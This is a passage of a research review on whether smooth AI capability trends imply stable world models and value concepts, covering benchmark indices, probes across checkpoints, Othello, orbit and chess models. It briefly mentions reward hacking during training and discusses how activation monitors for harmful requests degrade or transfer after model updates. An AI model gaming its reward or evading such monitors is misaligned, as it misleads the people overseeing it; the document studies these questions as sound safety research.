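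The tools for such a study exist. Bayazit and colleagues mention earlier work that used crosscoders to compare models before and after post-training, although two endpoints cannot show how quickly a feature changed between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study that examined successive checkpoints of a model as it trained on human feedback. The study sorted the changes between checkpoints into four kinds of failure, including reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while people find its answers worse. Measures such as the reward model's uncertainty and the diversity of the answers helped predict later reward hacking. The prediction ranked a case that led to reward hacking above one that did not about 82 percent of the time. None of these measures tracked a concept inside the model, so developers could use them as a warning that training was going wrong, but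 not to tell whether the model's concepts had changed.

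## Capability trends across successive models

Researchers can study successive checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, but outsiders cannot do this for the most capable AI systems. The public data on those systems are mostly test scores for finished models, plotted by release date. The argument that smooth benchmark trends rule out sudden changes in a world model relies on these plots.

### Two ways to put models on one scale

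A single benchmark is seldom useful for long enough to show a trend. On the MMLU exam, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. Analysts have therefore built measures that cover both easy and hard tasks.

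METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human professional, not how long the model runs. METR tests each model on tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, a model completes 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

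The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind it. They gave each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88 percent. They chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

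The public index adjusts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores agree fairly well with METR's time horizon measure. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

### Changes of pace

Ho and colleagues estimated that progress among the best models nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence on its own, because their method also gave false positives in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration.

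Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a stronger case by testing how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores. For three of four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out long chains of thought before they answer. They started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before reasoning models.

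Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, had the best score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, at 162.5. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Epoch AI's trend line had predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174, so the new model seems to be at the top of the range. But the scale may also have changed. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, and it changed its statistical method in November (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). GPT-4 scored 126 in the September data and is at 122 on Globaia's chart. If the new fit lowered the weakest models' scores, it may also have raised those of the strongest.

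The other half of the smooth-scaling reply has had a more dramatic break. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gave the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, reported that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the change may be smaller for other kinds of text. These are the main changes of pace:

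| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Time of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, best models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 4 months | 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falls by 0.022 a year | falls by 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

OpenAI's loss falls by 0.13 in ten months at the new rate, compared with about 0.02 at the old rate. Extrapolating the smooth curve of the previous three years would have missed most of the improvement.

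### How large a jump the trends exclude

None of the jumps on Epoch AI's index amounts to years of progress. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the index's trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at about 132.6, a difference of about nine months of progress at the old pace. The faster pace mattered more over time, but observers had months to notice it. This record looks more like the steady progress Christiano expected than the leap Yudkowsky feared.

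The trends have also supported useful forecasts. Ho and colleagues tested what an analyst would have predicted in September 2024, which was nearly the worst time to make a forecast because reasoning models were about to arrive. A straight line through the earlier scores gave predictions that were only slightly too low over the following year. Their later estimate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year on the public index. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 161 for June 2026, close to Claude Fable 5's actual score.

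Public leaderboards include many more models than a typical scaling study. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of leaderboard results, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. The curves were continuous and had no sharp transition, but they were non-monotonic, with performance falling in places before it rose again. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that a scoring rule can create a jump, and Sun and Wang's result suggests that a small sample of models can too.

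Average performance across many families of models can change gradually even when each family changes abruptly. Suppose ten families each go from failing a task to mastering it at a single model size, and that size is different for each family. As size increases, the average score rises in ten small steps. With hundreds of families, the rise would look smooth. Zhao and colleagues' small networks behaved similarly.

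The index also can't rule out jumps smaller than its scatter. In mid-November 2026, a new leading model could have scored 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line and still been within the 90 percent range. Six points is about five months of progress at the current pace. A developer can complete a training run in that time, so a jump caused by a reorganization of concepts during one run could easily fall within the scatter.

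### What an index smooths over

Ho and colleagues give each model its own capability score without using release dates or compute, so their method does not assume steady progress. A model that leaped ahead on every test would stand out. The regular trend is therefore evidence against such a leap.

A leap on one test would be much harder to see in the index. Suppose a model scores about 50 percent on each of ten equally informative benchmarks. Its successor scores 90 percent on one and the same as before on the other nine. The index rises about as much as if the successor had gained 4 points on every test.

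The slope α can also hide a sudden jump in scores. If scores on one benchmark rise from 5 to 95 percent between two models that do about equally well on other benchmarks, the fit can give that benchmark a very steep slope. The fit then attributes the jump to the benchmark, and the two models' estimated capabilities stay nearly the same.

The index also cannot show when performance on a benchmark's easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions, because Ho and colleagues used only overall scores. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports such changes on six multiple-choice tests. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then recovered, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily.

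Scores at the top of the scale are less informative for a different reason. The function σ reaches 100 percent only at infinite capability, so analysts have to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. Treating it as 99 percent puts the model 4.6/α units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9 percent puts it 6.9/α units above. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that this choice affects Epoch's new index. Using harder benchmarks reduces the problem but changes what the index measures.

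Two models with the same score may be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. The index also does not cover everything people want from AI. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks.

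When benchmark trends are used to judge an AI's goals, the most important factor is which subjects the benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues expect their benchmarks to be biased toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Scores on these tests could rise steadily even if a model's concept of consent changed suddenly, because hardly any of the questions depend on that concept.

### One line, different methods

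A scaling law describes what happens when developers use more compute and keep the method the same. The trend in released models mixes this with changes in method. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the compute used in training and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from families of Llama models, in which each family used one method at several sizes. Its average value was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total growth at the frontier. Put another way, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year, although the estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

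In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The growth therefore does not come from applying one method at ever larger scale.

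Kaplan also explained that loss is an incomplete guide to these models because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, lists these values for OpenAI's models. The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
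| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Ability can rise substantially while loss stays flat. The reasoning model o1 has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

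That gain need not involve new concepts. A model that reasons at length can combine its existing concepts over many steps to solve problems it could not solve in one. This explanation fits the results for Tülu 3.1, in which reinforcement learning seemed to shift the model toward some of its existing methods. Whether reinforcement learning instead changed the concepts themselves cannot be determined from the scores alone.

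The trend line for the best models also combines results from different companies. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. If this is right, a forecaster who looked only at the leading model at each date would have mistaken one company's change of method for a change across the whole field.

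### Continuity across models and within one

Small gains in capability from one model to the next do not imply that each model's concepts change gradually during training, because each new model usually starts from random weights and forms its own concepts.

Suppose a company releases one model in June that scores 160 and another in September that scores 163. The small difference doesn't show how either model changed during training, because the scores come from two separate networks, each measured after its training ended. The September model may have gone through rapid changes during training like those in Pythia's output layer, or others that nobody has looked for.

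Benchmark scores can also jump without a sudden change in how a model represents the world. A company might find a much better training method and release a model that scores 20 points higher than its predecessor, even though every concept in the new model formed gradually and its goals all kept their meaning. Its developers would still have to adapt their probes and safety tests to the new model, which is a translation problem like de Blanc's.

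If each model behaves much like the last, developers can test their methods on one model and expect them to work reasonably well on the next. They can also use a weaker, trusted model to help check a stronger one. Capability trends support this strategy as far as ability is concerned, but two models with similar scores can still organize their concepts differently, as Nielsen and colleagues found in image classifiers with nearly the same loss.

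The two kinds of continuity can overlap, since developers sometimes train an existing model further and release the result as a new one. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, which is consistent with both coming from the same pretrained network but does not prove it. If they did, their two points on the plot show one network at two moments. A gap of 15.5 points between them would then be a good reason to compare their internal features, which OpenAI could do with checkpoints from the training in between.

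Companies also release only some of the models they train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. If a company holds back such a model and releases an intermediate one first, the public trend is smoother than the company's own progress.

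### What a break in the trend would reveal

A sudden change in slope is evidence that developers have changed how they make or use models, but it does not show what they changed. Around the time of the 2024 break, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models produce reasoning before answering, and spent more compute on each answer. Spending more compute per answer can raise a model's score without changing its weights or concepts. For example, if a model solves a problem on 20 percent of independent attempts and can recognize a correct solution, ten attempts raise its success rate to 89 percent.

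The break in OpenAI's loss is different. Extra attempts and longer reasoning do not lower pretraining loss, so the break means that the newer networks predict the test code better. They may have learned new concepts, or they may have trained on more code and become better at using familiar ones. Comparing losses on many kinds of text would help distinguish these possibilities, since an improvement confined to code would suggest a change in the training data.

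The range of subjects in which a trend breaks is also evidence about the cause. Epoch AI found accelerations mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and so supply the reward for reinforcement learning. This pattern suggests intensive training on particular skills. Simultaneous improvement in subjects that developers had not targeted would more strongly suggest a general change in how models represent the world, though better data or a larger network could also cause it.

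To learn whether concepts had been reorganized, researchers would have to hold the other causes fixed. They could compare models with the same limit on reasoning, test the networks before reinforcement learning, and then follow particular concepts through closely spaced checkpoints. Usually only the developers can do this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version. Even researchers at the two organizations, who had access to that evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

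## Direct tests of world models and value concepts

A few experiments have looked directly at the concepts that models use. Some used board games or simulated planets, where researchers know which concepts a good predictor should have. Others tracked the concepts of harm, malice or morality across versions of a language model.

### A test for a change of ontology

A model's ontology changes when the model starts to draw different distinctions between things or to relate them differently. De Blanc translated the states of the new corridor into states of the old one, and the same approach is a workable way to test neural networks for such changes.

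For a passage x, an earlier checkpoint produces activations h₀(x) and a later one produces h₁(x). Researchers would run many ordinary passages through both checkpoints and fit a map A that brings Ah₁(x) close to h₀(x). They would then test the map on new passages. If predictions carry over, the earlier network should still predict well with Ah₁(x) in place of its own activations. A probe that scored situations by a goal at the earlier checkpoint should also score them just as accurately from Ah₁(x) if that goal carries over.

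The map has to be simple, for example linear, because a sufficiently powerful map could reconstruct the passage from h₁(x) and compute the old concept from scratch. Its success would then show only that h₁(x) still contained the information in the passage. But even a powerful map cannot recover a distinction that is missing from h₁, because it must give two passages with the same h₁ the same score, even if the old probe scored them differently.

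Some changes only refine a concept. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a language model's activations that makes its answers more malicious. The direction shifted during pretraining, and the malicious text became more sadistic. Early versions of the direction still made the finished model more malicious, so the concept seems to have gained detail while remaining the same concept.

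Other changes re-encode a concept, moving it to a different pattern of activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, nearly ran the translation test on this kind of change. Duan trained probes to detect harmful requests, private information and two other safety-related properties in two language models, then updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). After light fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of the tests. Duan then fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, without labels. In a smaller set of tests, the map repaired all 111 probes that needed it, restoring at least half of the lost AUC or bringing it above 0.70. Probes for private information, which had lost 0.13 to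 0.15, returned to almost exactly their original AUC. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of passages made the probes worse. The updates and the models were small, but the concepts had clearly moved rather than disappeared.

A replaced concept has no simple counterpart in the later model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on planetary orbits, and some represented the force on a planet while others represented the shape of its whole orbit. These were separate networks, so they illustrate replacement without showing it happen during training. The test would separate the possibilities roughly like this:

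| Old probe, unchanged | Old probe, after mapping | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The concept kept its encoding, perhaps with more detail |
| Fails | Works | Works | The model re-encoded the concept |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The model rebuilt the concept from other parts, or the map is too crude |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model dropped the concept, or no longer encodes it in a way a probe can read |

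### How much of the board an Othello model keeps

In Othello, two players place tiles on a 64-square board and flip each other's tiles. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations. When Li and colleagues edited those activations to change a square, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

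Later researchers got much better results from simple probes when they labeled each tile as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The two sets of labels carry the same information, given whose turn it is. Someone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such models rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a few examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. They scored both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had learned to predict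 Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score.

The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. They found the same tendency in models that predicted steps along a line of up to five positions, a setting much like de Blanc's corridor. With five positions, every model's top prediction was always a legal step, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating inputs that lead to the same position alike.

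The two kinds of experiment are compatible because a model can represent the board and use it for moves, but rely on a coarser representation when it learns a new task. That matters for values, because developers often teach them with a limited set of examples and depend on the model to generalize sensibly. For example, if developers wanted a model to care about having more tiles than its opponent, a model that treated boards with the same legal moves alike would learn the goal badly, since those boards can have different tile counts. Vafa and colleagues tested the models on tasks of this kind, including which colour had more tiles, and those that relied more on the board generally did better.

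### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to test whether it would learn only the orbits or also the force behind them. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

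Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. They searched for a formula that matched its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force seemed to depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they ran the same search on a comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time. The original model was therefore a nearly perfect predictor that had not learned concepts from which it could easily recover Newton's law.

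Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun. They also added noise to the past positions during training to teach the model to recover from its own errors.

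Even then, the concepts a model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With only the last two, a probe explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the force but only about 90 percent of the variation in the shape of the orbit. With 100, it explained about 90 percent for force and 99.8 percent for shape. Models that could use more positions also predicted better, because fitting a curve through many points averages out noise. In this case, the models with lower error had learned something closer to Kepler's description of the orbit's shape than to Newton's force.

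The two sets of concepts are easy to translate in this simulation. In suitable units, a planet at distance r from the sun with speed v has an orbit whose longer radius a satisfies

1/a = 2/r − v².

A planet at distance 1 with v² = 1.5 therefore has a = 2. A goal about the size of the orbit would have a precise counterpart in a model that tracked only position and velocity, although a linear map would not find it exactly. So a failed linear test does not prove that a goal has lost its meaning. In a more complex world, nobody may know the formula needed to find the counterpart.

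These results weaken the smooth-scaling reply's step from good prediction to stable concepts, though they compare separate networks.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied how concepts formed in its network during a single run of a million training steps. They took human concepts from the scoring rules of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops. They then trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and checkpoint, using positions from human games.

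Many of the concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, just as AlphaZero's choice of moves changed sharply. A second training run went much the same way. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn a broad set of concepts at about the same time, with a visible effect on its behaviour.

Later changes were more gradual. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the human concepts. Early in training, material (the value of the pieces each side has) mattered most. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only relatively late. A goal of capturing as much material as possible would therefore have matched AlphaZero's early judgement fairly well, but its later judgement much less well. AlphaZero's actual goal stayed the same because the rules of chess define a win, whatever concepts the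 network uses. No comparable rules outside the model define goals such as honesty.

The probes can find only concepts that a person thought to define. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero without a list of human concepts and found features in its play that are absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the new concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them.

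### Do all good models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right and human concepts are part of that model, further training should bring an AI's concepts closer to people's. Even a sudden reorganization of the AI's world model might then help a goal keep its meaning.

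AlphaZero gives the hypothesis some support because it learned concepts like king safety without any human examples. Critics point out that most of the other evidence comes from models trained on the same human photographs, text and code, which could explain why those models agree. They also doubt that reality has a single best description for models to converge on. Physicists use different concepts at different scales, and even the textbook link between heat and the motion of atoms requires choosing which details to average over.

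Recent experiments mostly suggest that whether models converge on similar representations depends on how they are set up. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on the same orbits learned different concepts when only the context length changed. Nielsen and colleagues found that image classifiers with different random starting weights arranged the same ten categories differently, though wider networks agreed more.

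A stricter test would find a concept in a new model without using any examples of the concept from that model. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a method for this. The method records how several models represent a shared set of reference texts, called anchors, and expresses each behaviour's direction relative to them. It then reconstructs the direction in a new model from that model's activations on the same anchors. This can work only if different model families arrange the behaviour similarly relative to the anchors.

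Even if models converge on the same concepts by the end of training, one could reach them gradually and another through a sudden reorganization over a few hundred steps. The hypothesis therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who trains values into a model halfway through.

### When moral distinctions appear

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B for moral distinctions at 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from the start of training to step 36,000. One set of probes separated sentences that differ in a single morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Another used sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as whether someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him.

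The paper describes the accuracy of the probes for moral words as rising from chance to a plateau within one 1,000-step interval, but its measurements show a somewhat slower rise. Average accuracy was 59 percent at the start, 73 percent at step 1,000 and 94 percent at step 4,000, then stayed about level. Reblitz-Richardson calls the change "step-like at this resolution" and does not claim a true discontinuity.

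The distinctions that depend on context appeared later and more gradually. Probes for these distinctions first reached an average accuracy of 70 percent at step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for moral words. That order is weak evidence by itself, because the sentences with moral words are much easier to sort by vocabulary alone. A classifier that only counted words sorted 86 percent of them correctly, compared with 63 percent of the sentences that depend on context.

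A stronger test used four kinds of context, such as a person's motive or the target of an action. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the words that hinted at the right answer. Accuracy rose from 55 percent at the start of training to 67 percent at step 2,000, 78 percent at step 5,000 and about 82 percent at step 9,000. It was 85 percent in the finished model, while the word counter scored 60 percent. The model therefore represents something about moral context that single words do not explain.

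Reblitz-Richardson lists three further controls that he did not run: testing the probes on words absent from their training data, rephrasing the sentences, and swapping words to mislead the probes. He argues that the test on unseen kinds of context is stronger than all three together, but leaves rephrasing to future work. Distinguishing a motive to protect from a motive to humiliate also falls well short of understanding consent or harm in an unfamiliar situation.

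To look for changes after accuracy levelled off, he added random noise to the activations and found the smallest amount that pushed a probe's accuracy below 60 percent. For moral words, this amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but when he adjusted for the size of the activations, it rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0. The adjusted values do not support the conclusion that the representation changed drastically or became more fragile.

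Reblitz-Richardson found a clearer difference by fine-tuning an early checkpoint on fables, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text by Darwin. The model trained on moral statements tolerated less noise than the others, which accuracy alone would not have revealed because the probes ended at 74 or 75 percent in all three cases. After an adjustment for activation size, the gap in noise tolerance shrank by about two-thirds and was barely distinguishable from chance.

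### Carrying old directions to newer models

Because Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes at every checkpoint, his results cannot show whether a later distinction is the same as an earlier one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this more directly by fixing a direction at one checkpoint and applying it at later ones. They had OLMo-3-7B write as a malicious character and as a harmless one, and took the difference v between the average activations. To steer a later checkpoint, they changed its activations h to

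h + cμv/‖v‖,

where μ is the typical length of that checkpoint's activations and c sets the strength of the push. Another language model then judged how malicious the answers were. They repeated this for flattery, rudeness and humour.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and directions from very early checkpoints still steered the model after all of its post-training. This counts against the idea that training repeatedly erases such concepts and builds new ones. However, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a push along an early direction goes about 30 percent as far along the final direction as a push of the same size along the final direction itself. That overlap may be enough to make a model sound malicious, even if the early and final checkpoints would differ in what they classify as malice in a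 difficult case.

The result was less consistent in Apertus-8B. Malice directions taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained model, while directions for rudeness and flattery mostly kept working. Apertus may have re-encoded malice late in training, or post-training may have made the model harder to steer toward malice. Mapping the old direction into the new activations before applying it would help distinguish these explanations.

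Probes for harmful requests have also kept working after large changes in some models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four pretrained models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on long chains of reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or 87 percent at 30 degrees. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, and across all eight successors AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

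Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the whole representation seems to have shifted together. But other updates damaged probes more. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same prompts and found that light training to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by roughly 8 to 10 points in a smaller model. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of anchors made this drop much smaller.

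A probe that keeps working may also have been detecting the wrong concept from the start. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29 and 42 percent of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, so they had partly learned to detect whether a request sounded harmful. Their success on later models shows that this mixture of real and apparent harm persisted, but it is little evidence of whether a more accurate concept of harm did.

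*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) is the closest experiment to the original worry about capability training, though it did not involve values. It followed a probe for information that a model tracks from its prompt while reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing code. The old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A new probe trained at the last checkpoint scored 0.792, recovering only about half of the loss. Some of the information had become harder for any linear probe to read, although according to the paper, the comparison does not separate rotation from lost information.

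Further training can also blur a distinction that goals might depend on. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained finished chat models on invented documents to give them new beliefs, for example that a made-up company exists. The models also became less able to tell real things from fictional ones that the documents never mentioned. Qwen3-14B's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 percent to 55 percent. Probes trained on the original model also got worse at separating real from fictional, with AUC falling from 0.84 to 0.65. A change in how the model encodes the distinction cannot explain all of this, because the model's own answers changed. If the model had a goal of protecting real people, that goal would now also cover some fictional people.

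The damage was smaller when Nutter and colleagues trained an earlier checkpoint, from before post-training, on the same documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the finished model. The probability for Harry Potter rose to only 25 percent, and the new beliefs were at least as strong. The change in weights still had its intended effect on the later checkpoint, which is further evidence of continuity between the two.

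### An experiment still to run

Researchers have reused directions for traits like malice across checkpoints, and probes for harm across finished models. No published experiment seems to have applied a fixed probe for a moral concept to closely spaced checkpoints, either late in pretraining or during long capability training after value training, though the components for such an experiment already exist.

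Researchers would start with a checkpoint that has had some value training and choose a concept such as consent. They would train a probe and a steering direction for it on cases where the concept and its likely stand-ins disagree, such as a story that contains the word "agreed" although the person had no real choice. They would then continue training the model on mathematics or programming, saving a checkpoint about every hundred steps and extra ones just after each change of data. At each checkpoint, they would apply the old probe unchanged, apply it again through a map fitted to unlabelled text, and train a new probe for comparison. They would also test whether the steering direction still changed the model's decisions in the difficult cases, since a probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't act on.

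If the smooth-scaling reply is right, a simple map between neighbouring checkpoints in this experiment should keep both the old probe and the steering direction working as long as the loss curve is smooth. This prediction would fail if both stopped working within a few hundred steps and no simple map restored them, while the loss curve stayed smooth.
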